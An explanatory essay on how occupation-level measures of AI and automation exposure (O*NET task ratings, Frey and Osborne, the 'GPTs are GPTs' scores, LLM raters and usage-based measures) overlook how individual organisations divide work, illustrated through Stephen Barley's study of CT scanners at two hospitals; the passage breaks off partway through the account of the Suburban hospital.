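# Why occupation-level measures of automation miss how work is done in organisations, and what Barley's studies of technology at work show instead

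## Tasks, occupations and the organisations where work is done

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through a patient from many angles, and a computer turns the readings into cross-sectional pictures of the body. A routine scan involves many decisions, such as the voltage and current of the X-ray tube, the length of the scan and the field of view. Two occupations usually share the work. Radiologic technologists (called radiographers in many countries) run the machine and radiologists, who are doctors, read the pictures, but either could choose the settings.

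Stephen Barley, an American scholar of work and organisations, followed two Massachusetts hospitals as they started to use CT scanners, and in 1986 he published an account of who made the decisions. Both hospitals had the same kind of scanner, but at one the technologists came to make many of the routine decisions on their own, while at the other the doctors went on making most of them for months. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) recount this in a later analysis of his material, *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*.

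Economists who estimate how much of employment a technology could affect usually work from a national list of the tasks typical of each occupation rather than from studies of individual workplaces. They judge which tasks the technology could do and combine the judgements into one number per occupation. Both of the hospitals Barley studied employed radiologists and technologists, so these occupations would get the same numbers in each. Some researchers consider this a reasonable simplification. Others, mostly those who study workplaces closely, think it leaves out what matters most, which is how each organisation does its work.

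### Task, job, occupation

*Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2010) set the standard definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as reading an X-ray. A skill is a capability of the worker, and the same skill can be used in several tasks.

A job is the set of tasks that one employer gives to one worker. An occupation is a category that statisticians use to group similar jobs across all employers. Economists sometimes treat the two as the same. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2009) build a model in which a job "or, more broadly, an occupation" is an indivisible bundle of tasks that every worker in the occupation performs. But their own survey of American workers found people in the same occupation doing different tasks.

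CT technologists, for example, fall under *Radiologic Technologists and Technicians*, a task list on a state careers site that includes taking patients to and from exam rooms, operating mobile X-ray equipment at the bedside, checking equipment for faults and keeping a current file of examination protocols. A protocol is a written or customary rule on who does a task, in what order and to what standard. A CT protocol mostly fixes the settings for one kind of examination. *Compliance with AAPM Practice Guideline 1.a* describes a university hospital where the lead CT technologist has 40% of a full-time post for looking after these protocols. That person enters the changes on each scanner, tells the billing staff about them, and advises colleagues on how long patients of different ages can realistically hold their breath. A technologist who scans patients all week has the same occupation but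 a different job.

The task can also move to another occupation. Konrad, Nischwitz and colleagues (2026), in *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening*, surveyed 71 lung-screening centres in 29 countries and found that a single profession set up the CT protocol in 47 of them. Radiologists did so in 34 of those centres and another profession in the other 13. Centres took part voluntarily through professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for screening centres generally, but the profession responsible does vary between centres.

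Radiographers at five South African hospitals gave similarly mixed answers when Buthelezi, Gumede and Ramashia (2026), in *Radiographers' Paediatric CT Radiation Dose Consideration*, asked them who decides which protocol to use. About 42% of the answers named the radiologist, 25% the radiographer, and another 25% an application specialist, someone trained to use the particular scanner. This evidence is weaker because only 50 people replied and the published figures do not separate the hospitals, so some of the spread could come from colleagues in the same department disagreeing about who is in charge.

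Lists of an occupation's tasks therefore need a cutoff. The American Registry of Radiologic Technologists (ARRT), which certifies technologists in the United States, normally lists an activity if at least 40% of surveyed technologists say they perform it, according to its *Task Inventories*, so an activity can count as typical even if up to 60% of those surveyed never do it. This rule is sensible for writing an exam syllabus, but the resulting list does not describe any particular technologist's work.

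### Exposure

Exposure is the degree to which a technology could do a task, or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An occupation's exposure score is the average exposure of its listed tasks. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) stress that such measures assess whether automating a task is feasible, and do not cover the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast anyone adopts the technology.

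Even feasibility has several meanings. In a review of automation forecasts, the research group Epoch AI distinguishes between technology that performs a task outright, technology that makes the worker faster at it, and technology that lowers the skill it requires. The reviewers complain that much of the literature measuring automation does not separate these.

Suppose new software could propose the settings for every CT scan. Choosing settings would then be a highly exposed task. An occupation-level score would count that exposure toward technologists or radiologists, depending on whose task list includes it. But in an actual hospital, the software would change the work of whoever chooses the settings there.

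### How economists came to tasks

Until about 2000, economists usually studied technology and wages with what Acemoglu and Autor call the canonical model. It had two kinds of worker, high-skilled and low-skilled, and new technology made one kind or the other more productive. The pay of college graduates depended on whether technology raised demand for them faster than their supply grew. The model tracked the American college premium well.

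The model also had trouble explaining why the real earnings of low-skilled American men had fallen over four decades, because technical progress in the model always raises everyone's wages. It had similar trouble explaining why employment was growing in well-paid and badly paid occupations while the share in middle-paid occupations was shrinking. And it could not represent a machine taking over part of someone's work, because it treated a worker's skill and a worker's tasks as the same thing.

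Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, started from the machine instead. They looked at work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation or passing on information, and asked which ones a computer could perform. Their answer was the "routine" ones, meaning tasks that a machine can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line was routine. Driving through city traffic was not, since nobody could write down the rules a driver follows. (The dividing line has moved since, as machine learning took on tasks for which nobody wrote the rules.)

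Their formal model is short enough to give whole. Output *Q* comes from routine labour *L*<sub>R</sub>, nonroutine labour *L*<sub>N</sub> and computer capital *C*:

*Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−β</sup> *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>, with β between 0 and 1.

The equation adds computers and routine workers together, which makes them perfect substitutes, so the wage for routine work must fall with the price of computing. It multiplies routine input by nonroutine input, which makes them complements, so more routine input, from people or machines, raises the value of an extra hour of nonroutine work. Cheaper computers therefore move workers from routine to nonroutine tasks.

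To test this, Autor and colleagues joined the task ratings in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue of occupations, to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, and the decline was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Those industries showed little sign of it in the 1960s, before most of the computers arrived. Changes in tasks could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

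That last result, from the economists themselves, partly supports the critics' point. Autor and colleagues showed that the work in an occupation can change while its label stays the same. But they measured how each occupation's average changed over time. Those averages do not show differences in how two employers divide the same work in the same year.

Acemoglu and Autor turned the idea into a general framework in a chapter published in 2011. Their model orders all the tasks in the economy from least to most complex. Workers have low, medium or high skill, and each task goes to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. Low-skilled workers therefore do the least complex tasks, high-skilled workers the most complex, and medium-skilled workers those in between. If machines become cheap enough to take over some of the middle tasks, medium-skilled workers have to move into neighbouring tasks that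 suit them less well. Their pay can then fall even as total output rises, a result the canonical model could not produce.

Analysing tasks instead of occupations also revealed similarities that occupational categories hide. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, points out that office clerks and assembly-line machine operators both do a great deal of routine work, though they are in quite different branches of the official classifications. The change also let economists separate kinds of technical change that they had lumped together. *Tasks at Work* (2026), a recent review chapter co-written by Pascual Restrepo, distinguishes technology that makes workers better at what they already do from technology that improves existing machines, transfers workers' tasks to machines, or creates new tasks.

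The framework also allows the same task to be done differently in different places. Autor's example is Nissan, which used robots extensively to build cars in Japan but used far fewer in India. The robots could do the same things in both countries, but Indian labour was cheaper. Cost is the usual explanation for such differences between workplaces, but it is less helpful in explaining differences between two hospitals in one state that bought the same scanner.

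### Watching the work

In their footnotes, Autor, Levy and Murnane cite Shoshana Zuboff's and Julian Orr's books on computers and other technology in the workplace, but remark that these do not cover economic implications. In another footnote, they acknowledge that their focus on tasks within given jobs leaves out changes in how firms organise production.

Fieldworkers mainly study those changes. A researcher in this tradition spends months in a workplace, watching people and writing down what they do, often before and after a new machine arrives. Orr followed photocopier repair technicians. Others have studied surgical teams, and Black and colleagues draw on that work for an example. Surgeons who take up less-invasive techniques have to rely more than before on what nurses and technicians tell them, and the technique tends to fail where doctors cannot change how they deal with the nurses.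 No single person's task list would reveal this problem, because it lies in how people in different jobs work together.

Barley co-founded Stanford's Center for Work, Technology and Organization and co-directed it for two decades. He edited the journal *Administrative Science Quarterly* in the 1990s and later moved to the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). According to UCSB's announcement of his 2020 book, *Work and Technological Change*, it sets out a role-based theory of how technologies change organisations. A role here is what a person in a position does and how others expect that person to behave towards them. For the CT study, Barley shadowed doctors and technologists before the scanners came into use and for nearly nine months afterwards, so he could see who decided what and when that changed.

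This kind of research treats work as a situated practice, meaning work as people actually do it in one place, with its colleagues, rules, equipment and habits. One important source is the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, which studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had assumed that users would follow a plan, and the system interpreted each action as a step in it. Users instead worked out what to do from whatever the machine had just done, so their actions and the system's responses repeatedly failed to match. Suchman concluded that people draw on plans while acting, but that plans do not determine what they do. In a hospital, this means that "keep a current file of examination protocols" fairly describes a duty but is a poor guide to who decides how to scan a particular patient on a given afternoon.

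Comparing two hospitals can show that the same machine is compatible with two divisions of labour, but not how common either one is or how far a national average would mislead. Black and colleagues, who admire Barley's study, observed in 2004 that few researchers had tried to build a general account from such cases.

### What the two sides disagree about

Occupation-level scores leave out differences between organisations because every job with the same label gets the same score. Autor notes that task measures assigned to occupations overlook all the variation among the people in them, and are at best "a rough approximation". It is unclear how large this variation is and how much of it comes from the organisation. Some may come from individual workers, who differ in how long they have been there and in what they are good at.

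Whether this omission matters may depend on how the scores are used. A labour ministry that wants to know which occupations a technology could affect may not need to know that some hospitals leave the settings to technologists and others do not, provided the differences roughly cancel out. A manager deciding how many technologists to hire for one department cannot count on this. For researchers who use the scores to explain wages or hiring, it depends on whether the errors cancel out or lean one way. Autor gives a reason to expect some bias, at least over time. If tasks within occupations tend to shift in the same direction as employment between occupations, a fixed list of tasks will keep understating how much work has shifted.

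## How an occupation's exposure score is calculated

Most exposure scores for the United States begin with O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a public database of the tasks typical of each occupation. The US Department of Labor sponsors O*NET, which replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* that Autor, Levy and Murnane used.

### How O*NET surveys workers

O*NET's staff profile about 900 occupations, drawing on workers, analysts, job postings, web research and machine learning. For many occupations, though, the figures for each task come from a survey of people who do the work.

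O*NET's statistical filing for 2024 to 2027 describes a two-stage sample. Staff first pick workplaces from a commercial list of about 18 million, concentrating on the industries where an occupation is common. A contact person at each workplace then lists the employees in up to five occupations, and staff choose at random from that list, taking no more than eight people in any one occupation from the same workplace.

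The sample does not cover every kind of workplace. Interviewers lost credibility when they asked hospitals about bricklayers, so the staff now aim to cover only the industries and workplace sizes that employ at least half of an occupation's workers. When they tested this on 18 occupations, reducing the coverage from 80% to 50% barely changed the averages. This is good evidence about the averages but weak evidence that workplaces are alike, because differences in opposite directions would cancel out in an average.

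Each worker receives one of three questionnaires, on work activities, working conditions or knowledge. O*NET aims for 20 completed copies of each and publishes an occupation's results once it has 15 usable copies of each. All three include the same questions about tasks, so a task figure from the survey is normally based on answers from at least 45 people.

The O*NET staff weight the answers to correct for unequal chances of selection and for people who did not reply, and to match the occupation's actual spread across industries. They then publish one mean or percentage per item for the whole occupation. They release no figures for subgroups, partly to protect confidentiality and partly because the samples are too small. The staff use the industry, region and size of each respondent's workplace to calculate the average, but someone who downloads the data cannot recover these details. The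 published standard deviation indicates how much the respondents disagreed, but not whether they disagreed because they worked for different employers.

O*NET designed the estimates to distinguish one occupation from another, and the filing states that they are not meant to capture "all of the subtle differences between jobs in different industries".

The averages are also fairly rough. With 15 to 25 respondents, the typical 95% confidence interval extends 0.6 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Response rates have fallen too. Between 2020 and 2022, 39% of eligible workplaces and 48% of sampled workers took part, compared with 68% and 63% since the survey began in 2001. O*NET has responded by sampling more workplaces and relying more on "occupation experts", who have at least five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor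 in the occupation.

### Rating the tasks

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, produced the best-known early scores in their 2013 paper *The Future of Employment*. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing ones they felt sure about. They then trained a statistical classifier to reproduce the labels from nine O*NET ratings of abilities they thought machines lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and 47% of American employment was in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

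Frey and Osborne looked at task descriptions when they labelled the 70 occupations, but they labelled each occupation as either automatable or not, even if some of its tasks were automatable and others were difficult to automate. Later researchers who started from individual workers' own tasks got much lower figures than 47%.

The scores that researchers now use most come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. The team rated tasks one at a time for exposure to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. They used an edition of O*NET that listed 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations.

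The rater had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop, any software or computer equipment mentioned in the task, and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless someone supplied it. The rater judged whether access to the model would cut the time needed for the task by at least half, at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the output would not notice or care that the worker had help. The rater then chose one of four labels.

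| Label | Meaning | Example from the rubric or based on it | Usual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality | Repairing equipment after an inspection | 0 |
| E1 | The model can do so on its own, through a chat window | Applying theory to develop new computing technology | 1 |
| E2 | The model could do so with further software that is easy to imagine | Booking a restaurant table | 0.5 |
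| E3 | The model could do so if it could also handle images | Reading text from scanned documents | 0.5 |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in their analysis. They acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they set it high partly because they guessed that real time savings would be smaller than the raters estimated.

The rubric tests for speed, and a task can pass while a person remains in charge. One of its examples, an allergist prescribing medication, is labelled E2 because the model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, although a doctor still has to make the final decision. Negotiating a contract is also labelled E2, with a note that many people would have to agree to use the new tools.

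Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both their human raters and GPT-4, the OpenAI model they also used as a rater, tended to have trouble with tasks where several people would have to change their habits, or where a regulation or norm called for human judgement. How hard it is to change those habits differs from one organisation to another, and a rater who sees only a sentence about the task can't tell.

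The human raters mostly labelled "detailed work activities", short descriptions that several occupations can share, so many of them did not know which occupation they were rating. The team then converted these labels into task ratings. One activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier handing over money and an online merchant emailing a receipt. The team found discrepancies of this kind and collected extra labels where disagreement was greatest. The raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology well but knew much less about most of the occupations.

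Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks about whether the model alone could halve the time. This is only slightly better than chance. Each side judged that the model could do so for about 15% of tasks, and labels assigned at random in that proportion would match about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22. It rose to 0.59 when E2 tasks were included at half credit, and the two sides agreed more closely after the team averaged the task labels by occupation.

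### From many tasks to one number

The score for occupation *k* is a weighted average of the ratings of its tasks:

*S*<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>k,i</sub> × *r*<sub>k,i</sub>

Here *r*<sub>k,i</sub> is the rating of task *i* in occupation *k*, and *w*<sub>k,i</sub> is the share of the occupation's working time spent on that task. The shares add up to one.

O*NET does not record how long tasks take, so researchers have to estimate the shares another way. Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built more detailed weights from the survey's questions about frequency. Workers say whether a task is part of their job and, if so, rate how often they do it on a seven-point scale. Bouquet and Sheffi convert each answer into a number of occurrences a year,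 such as 260 for "daily" and 2,080 for "hourly or more". They average these numbers across the respondents, counting people who never do the task as zero, and divide each task's average by the total for all the occupation's tasks.

Suppose 80% of technologists do a task every working day and the other 20% never do it. The task's average frequency is 0.8 × 260 = 208 times a year per technologist, the same as if every technologist did it 208 times.

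The method also assumes that every task takes equally long. A five-minute check done every working day therefore gets about eleven times the weight of a half-day job done twice a month, although the half-day job takes more than four times as many hours each month. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that this may understate rare but lengthy work. Their weights are still better than treating all tasks alike, because work is fairly concentrated, with an occupation's three largest tasks making up about 31% of its estimated labour input on average.

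The following example uses invented numbers for four tasks of a CT technologist. Suppose a chatbot alone could halve the time spent on the protocol file. Suppose also that software to propose scan settings would need a connection to the scanner, which makes choosing settings an E2 task. The last two columns split the occupation between two invented hospitals of equal size.

| Task | Rating | Time share, whole occupation | Time share, hospital A | Time share, hospital B |
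|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position patients and run scans | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Check equipment for faults | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Choose scan settings | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Keep the protocol file | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| **Exposure score** | | **0.20** | **0.35** | **0.05** |

The occupation's score is (0.50 × 0) + (0.20 × 0) + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.10 × 1) = 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the technologists at hospital A, who choose many of the settings and look after the protocols, and 0.05 for those at hospital B, where the radiologists do most of this. A researcher with O*NET data sees only the third column, and so can't see this difference between the hospitals.

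This step leaves out the employer, because *w* and *r* are indexed by occupation (*k*) and task (*i*) but not by organisation. To describe a particular hospital *o*, one would need *w*<sub>k,i,o</sub>, the time its technologists spend on the task, and *r*<sub>k,i,o</sub>, the difference the technology could make there.

In the example, 0.20 is the correct average of 0.35 and 0.05 because the ratings were the same at both hospitals. If only hospital A's scanners could accept the new software, choosing settings would rate 1 there and 0 at hospital B. The average rating would still be 0.5, and the occupational formula would still give the task 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. But the task would contribute 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 at hospital A and nothing at hospital B, an average of 0.15. The formula would understate the average by 0.05 because the hospital that spends more time on the task is also the one that can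 speed it up. If the software suited only hospital B instead, the formula would overstate the average by 0.05.

Firm-level scores are possible in principle. The team that produced the 2023 ratings has started on them in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025), which combines the ratings with data on individual firms.

### Adding workplace context

An O*NET task statement contains little information on which to base a rating, so it seems sensible to tell the rater more about the work. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tried this in *Who Counts as Exposed?* They had seven freely downloadable AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task using a rubric updated for current systems. Under this rubric, the models had to imagine an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software.

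For each pair, the models rated the task once from its description alone and once with added context. The context consisted of up to five passages from news and research, six "workplace descriptors", and instructions to split the task into parts and judge it by whichever part takes most of the time. The descriptors cover face-to-face discussion, responsibility for other people's health and safety, how automated the job is, the importance of accuracy, repetitive activity, and letters and memos.

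These descriptors come from O*NET's survey of working conditions, so they are averages for the occupation. Mouchel and colleagues attach the same six figures to every task in an occupation, and they state in the prompt that the figures are background facts about the job and do not measure the task. A model rating a technologist's tasks therefore has information on how often technologists in general talk to people face to face, but not on whether technologists in a given hospital may change a protocol without asking. Despite its name, the context adds information about *k* and *i* but none about *o*.

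Adding the context lowered the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311, and the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million. It changed the order of the tasks much less. Mouchel and colleagues checked the order against records of what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If one picks at random a task that people use Claude for and one that they do not, the first has the higher score 81.3% of the time without context and 79.7% of the time with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

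The context brought the spacing of the occupations' scores somewhat closer to that of Claude usage, raising the correlation from 0.60 to 0.66. But the researchers always included or omitted all parts of the context together, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the workplace descriptors contributed anything.

### How far the choices move the result

The largest difference between the new index and the 2023 scores came from E2 and E3, the tasks that AI could speed up given more software or the ability to handle images, and had little to do with what AI can do. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in these classes in 2023, while the seven newer models put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did.

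How much the E2 and E3 tasks should count is up to whoever builds the score. Eloundou and colleagues gave three versions, with no credit, half credit and full credit, and half credit became the usual one. By their human ratings, 3% of American workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only E1 counts. With full credit for the rest, as many as 49% have half or more exposed. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, in millions, for five levels of credit:

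| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 scores (GPT-4's ratings) | Mouchel and colleagues' index with context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

Depending on the weight, the same 2023 ratings can yield 5.5 million or 74.1 million highly exposed workers. The newer index gives a higher count of exposed workers than the old one when the weight is one half or less, and a lower count when it is above one half. Mouchel and colleagues call the weight a normative choice that no data can settle. This seems right for a national index meant to represent potential, but for a single employer much of the question is factual, because its staff can find out whether the software exists, whether it connects to their records and whether they are allowed to use it.

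Scores also vary with the rater. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading AI models the same tasks and the 2023 rubric. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%. The choice of rater also changed estimates of AI's effect on employment.

According to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, in which Yin's employer, Northwestern University, describes the study, the average share of a job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model. One model classed 3% of occupations as high-risk, while another classed 51% that way. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, and Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed.

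Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings of occupations barely correlate. If so, that is a bigger problem than scores that are consistently too high or too low, because many users care only about which occupations rank highest. Mouchel and colleagues found closer agreement. Their main index, which averages several models and fits them to Claude usage, ranks occupations much as GPT-4 did in 2023, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Averaging probably removes some of the quirks of individual models. The correlation also depends on giving E2 and E3 tasks half credit, and it drops to 0.54 if they get none.

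Yin and colleagues think the disagreement may partly reflect uncertainty about what "exposure" means. A model's ratings will be higher if exposure is taken to mean partial help with a task than if it is taken to mean replacing the worker. The 2023 rubric specifies halving the time a task takes, but raters must still imagine the worker, the workplace and any software that someone might build. Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because the technology under study is used to measure its own reach. They recommend that researchers report results from several models.

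### Scores built from conversations

Researchers can count what people already do with AI instead of asking what it could do. For two such measures, they match conversations with Claude or Microsoft's Bing Copilot to the tasks or work activities in O*NET.

Mouchel and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory calculate the Claude measure, which they call penetration. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in the traffic, about 0.0025% of the total, and scored 0.5 or more in the 2023 ratings. Tasks that meet both conditions get a value between 0.5 and 1, higher if people hand the work over to Claude and lower if they do it together with Claude. All others get zero. The researchers then average the task values for each occupation, using Claude's estimates of how long each task takes.

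Because of the second condition, the measure depends on GPT-4's 2023 labels as well as on how people use Claude. A task that GPT-4 labelled E0 has a penetration of zero however often people bring it to Claude. Only 7.6% of the tasks in Mouchel and colleagues' matched sample have a penetration above zero.

A zero can also mean that people do not use AI for the task, or that they use another company's model, a specialised product, or an internal system that does not appear in the logs. Lawyers, for example, often use dedicated legal services. A positive value is also ambiguous. About 24% of the tasks with recorded Claude use were rated E0 in Mouchel and colleagues' main index, mostly because people were using Claude for some drafting or record-keeping within a job whose main difficulty lay elsewhere.

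The users are also an unusual sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show that a score built from conversations depends on both what AI can do for a task and which occupations use the platform. Changing only the platform altered an estimate of employment effects by a factor of 1.9. Consumer and business channels of the same company gave estimates with opposite signs.

Mouchel and colleagues had a similar problem when they weighted their seven models to fit Claude usage. The weighting increased the ratio of average exposure between the best-paid and worst-paid fifths of workers from 3.9 to 4.9. They released the index with and without this fitting, and recommend the unfitted version to anyone interested in what AI can do.

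Conversation logs contain evidence from real workplaces, unlike O*NET ratings of future software, but the published scores leave out the workplace just as O*NET does. Anthropic reports penetration for each task description, without the occupation or the employer. If radiologists at one hospital and technologists at another both ask Claude about the wording of a protocol, their requests count toward the same total, and no one can tell from the score who was responsible for the protocol at either hospital.

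### What the makers say the scores mean

Eloundou and colleagues call exposure a proxy for potential economic impact, and they do not distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them. They do not predict when people will develop or adopt the tools. A high score means that AI could save workers significant time on many of their tasks, but not necessarily that it could fully automate those tasks. Frey and Osborne also did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear.

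Eloundou and colleagues also say it is unclear how far one can break an occupation down into tasks, and whether a task list leaves out things that competent workers do but nobody writes down. If the breakdown does not represent most of the work, they write, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

People who reuse the scores do not always repeat these warnings. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in an essay published by the AI company Cohere, describe the 2023 scores as a central input to the debate about the future of work, and argue that the scores' limitations have grown as they have become more widely used. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compares the 2023 scores with AI Occupational Exposure, an index that links AI applications to the abilities each occupation requires. Yu notes that neither measures deployment or job loss, and because both use O*NET, their agreement is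 not independent confirmation.

Mouchel and colleagues state that their index "is not a prediction of job loss". They think the main ethical risk is that someone will read it as one and use it to justify decisions about individual workers.

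## Barley's study of CT scanners in two hospitals

Barley began the study as a doctoral student at MIT and reported it in his thesis, *The professional, the semi-professional, and the machines* (1984). The professional in the title is the radiologist, and the semi-professional is the technologist. His 1986 article on the study is better known, and was later reprinted in a collection of research on strategy as *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (2007).

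Structuring is the process by which repeated interactions maintain or change how an organisation divides labour and authority. An "occasion" for structuring is an event, such as the arrival of a scanner, that disrupts the usual interactions and lets people settle into new ones.

Earlier research on technology and organisations had reached contradictory results. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Technology as an occasion for structuring*, some researchers held that technology determines how organisations work, some that people do, and some that the two interact, and field studies had supported all three views. Barley set out to explain these contradictions. Perhaps the same technology could lead to different results, even in similar places.

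### Radiologists and technologists before CT

Radiologists had long had more power than technologists. *Summary and reflection on 'Technology as an Occasion for Structuring'* (Huang, 2024), a reading of Barley's article, attributes the profession's power to its exclusive right to interpret medical images, which radiologists won by keeping out physicists, engineers and other doctors. Technologists looked after the patient during the examination and produced the image. They learned to run the equipment and recognise anatomy, but nobody taught them to interpret images, so even experienced ones had a limited ability to spot disease on an X-ray.

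Radiologists were trained both to produce images and to interpret them, so they could judge technologists' work, while technologists had little basis for judging theirs. Radiologists gave orders, and technologists usually carried them out without hesitation.

This arrangement worked because taking an X-ray and reading one were fairly separate skills. Black and colleagues call them operating expertise and diagnostic expertise, and argue that CT made them hard to separate. For each CT scan, someone has to decide which part of the body to cover, how thick each slice should be, and whether to give the patient a contrast agent, a substance that makes some tissues stand out. A slice that is too thick can hide a small abnormality. To make these choices well, the operator needs some idea of what the doctor is looking for, and the doctor needs some idea of how the settings affect the picture.

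CT was also so new that senior staff did not always have more experience with it. A technologist who had run a scanner elsewhere might have seen hundreds of cross-sectional images, while a senior radiologist might have seen very few. But there were no certification programmes for CT technologists at the time, so they had no formal way to acquire or prove diagnostic knowledge. The radiologists kept their credentials and authority, and could choose whether to be in the room and who would run the scan.

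According to Huang, radiologists in CT departments today normally set the protocols and technologists carry them out, although the surveys of lung-screening centres and South African hospitals suggest that this varies. When Suburban's scanner started up, the new unit had no standard procedures or defined roles.

### How Barley set up the comparison

Barley called the two hospitals Suburban and Urban. They had the same scanner and were similar in many other ways. Researchers who thought technology shaped organisations had explained away inconsistent results by adding conditions to their theories, such as the organisation's size, the complexity of its tasks, or how centralised it already was. Those conditions are less likely to explain differences between two similar radiology departments with the same machine.

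Barley began observing months before the scanners arrived, according to notes by the podcast Talking About Organizations. He kept watching for 37 weeks of scanning and sorted the exchanges he saw into what he called scripts. A script is a recurring pattern of interaction between two roles, such as one person asking for an order and the other giving it. The idea draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who analysed everyday behaviour as people playing parts for one another.

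Barley also counted who made the decisions, which let him check whether the change he saw in conversations also appeared in who ran the scans. In *Images of Imaging*, a later article about the fieldwork, he argued that watching people at work is compatible with quantitative analysis.

The two departments staffed the new scanner differently. Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and moved over two of its own technologists who did not. Urban recruited an experienced CT radiologist two months before the scanner arrived and paired him with one of its own radiologists, who had kept up with the literature on body scanning. Its eight technologists were skilled in other kinds of imaging, and four came from the hospital's head-scanning team, but none had used a body scanner.

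Barley divided each hospital's history into phases, two at Suburban and four at Urban. The staffing counts below are Black and colleagues'.

| Hospital and phase | When | Radiologists with CT experience | Technologists with CT experience | What changed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban 1: Negotiation of Discretion | First three weeks | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | The scanner came into use |
| Suburban 2: Usurping Autonomy | From day 21 | 1 of 6 | The same four people | Five radiologists new to CT joined the rota |
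| Urban 1: Negotiating Dependence | First four weeks | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | The scanner came into use |
| Urban 2: Constructing Ineptitude | Weeks 5 and 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | The radiologists withdrew to their office |
| Urban 3: Ensuring Ineptitude | Week 7 to day 105 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | The radiologists came back |
| Urban 4: Toward Independence | From day 105 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | Radiologists new to CT joined, and four technologists left |

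The zeros for Urban's technologists refer to their prior experience. They ran scans throughout, and Black and colleagues count the four who stayed after day 105 as experienced.

### Suburban

In the first weeks at Suburban, technologists often made decisions, such as setting the parameters for a scan, without asking the radiologist. The radiologist would then ask for information or an explanation, the technologist would give a reason, and the radiologist would usually endorse the choice. Barley called this script *unsought validation* because the technologists had not requested the approval. The exchange confirmed the radiologist's right to judge, but it also showed him that the technologist had a reason.

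When technologists did ask questions, their questions tended to show what they knew. In *anticipatory questioning*, a technologist asked a question and suggested an answer, the radiologist replied, the technologist stated the next steps, and the radiologist confirmed them. As a hypothetical example, a technologist might ask whether to repeat part of the scan with thinner slices because the area of interest was small. Asking this way requires an understanding of scanning, so mostly experienced technologists did it.

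The radiologist told the technologists how he wanted a scan done and often volunteered a reason. Barley called this *preference stating*. The main difference from an order is the reason, which lets a technologist apply the same thinking to the next patient.

The radiologist gave the technologists more discretion as they showed they could use it. By the end of the third week, Barley saw a tentative climate of joint problem-solving, which he thought close to an ideal of "complementary professions working in concert". The radiologist was still present and in charge, but he took part in fewer routine decisions.

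The rota then changed, and five of the hospital's radiologists, none experienced with CT, began taking turns in the scanning area. Some had sat in on scans during the first three weeks, but the new radiologist had always been there in charge, and they had often asked their questions through him. Now they had to deal directly with the technologists, two of whom knew considerably more about CT than they did.

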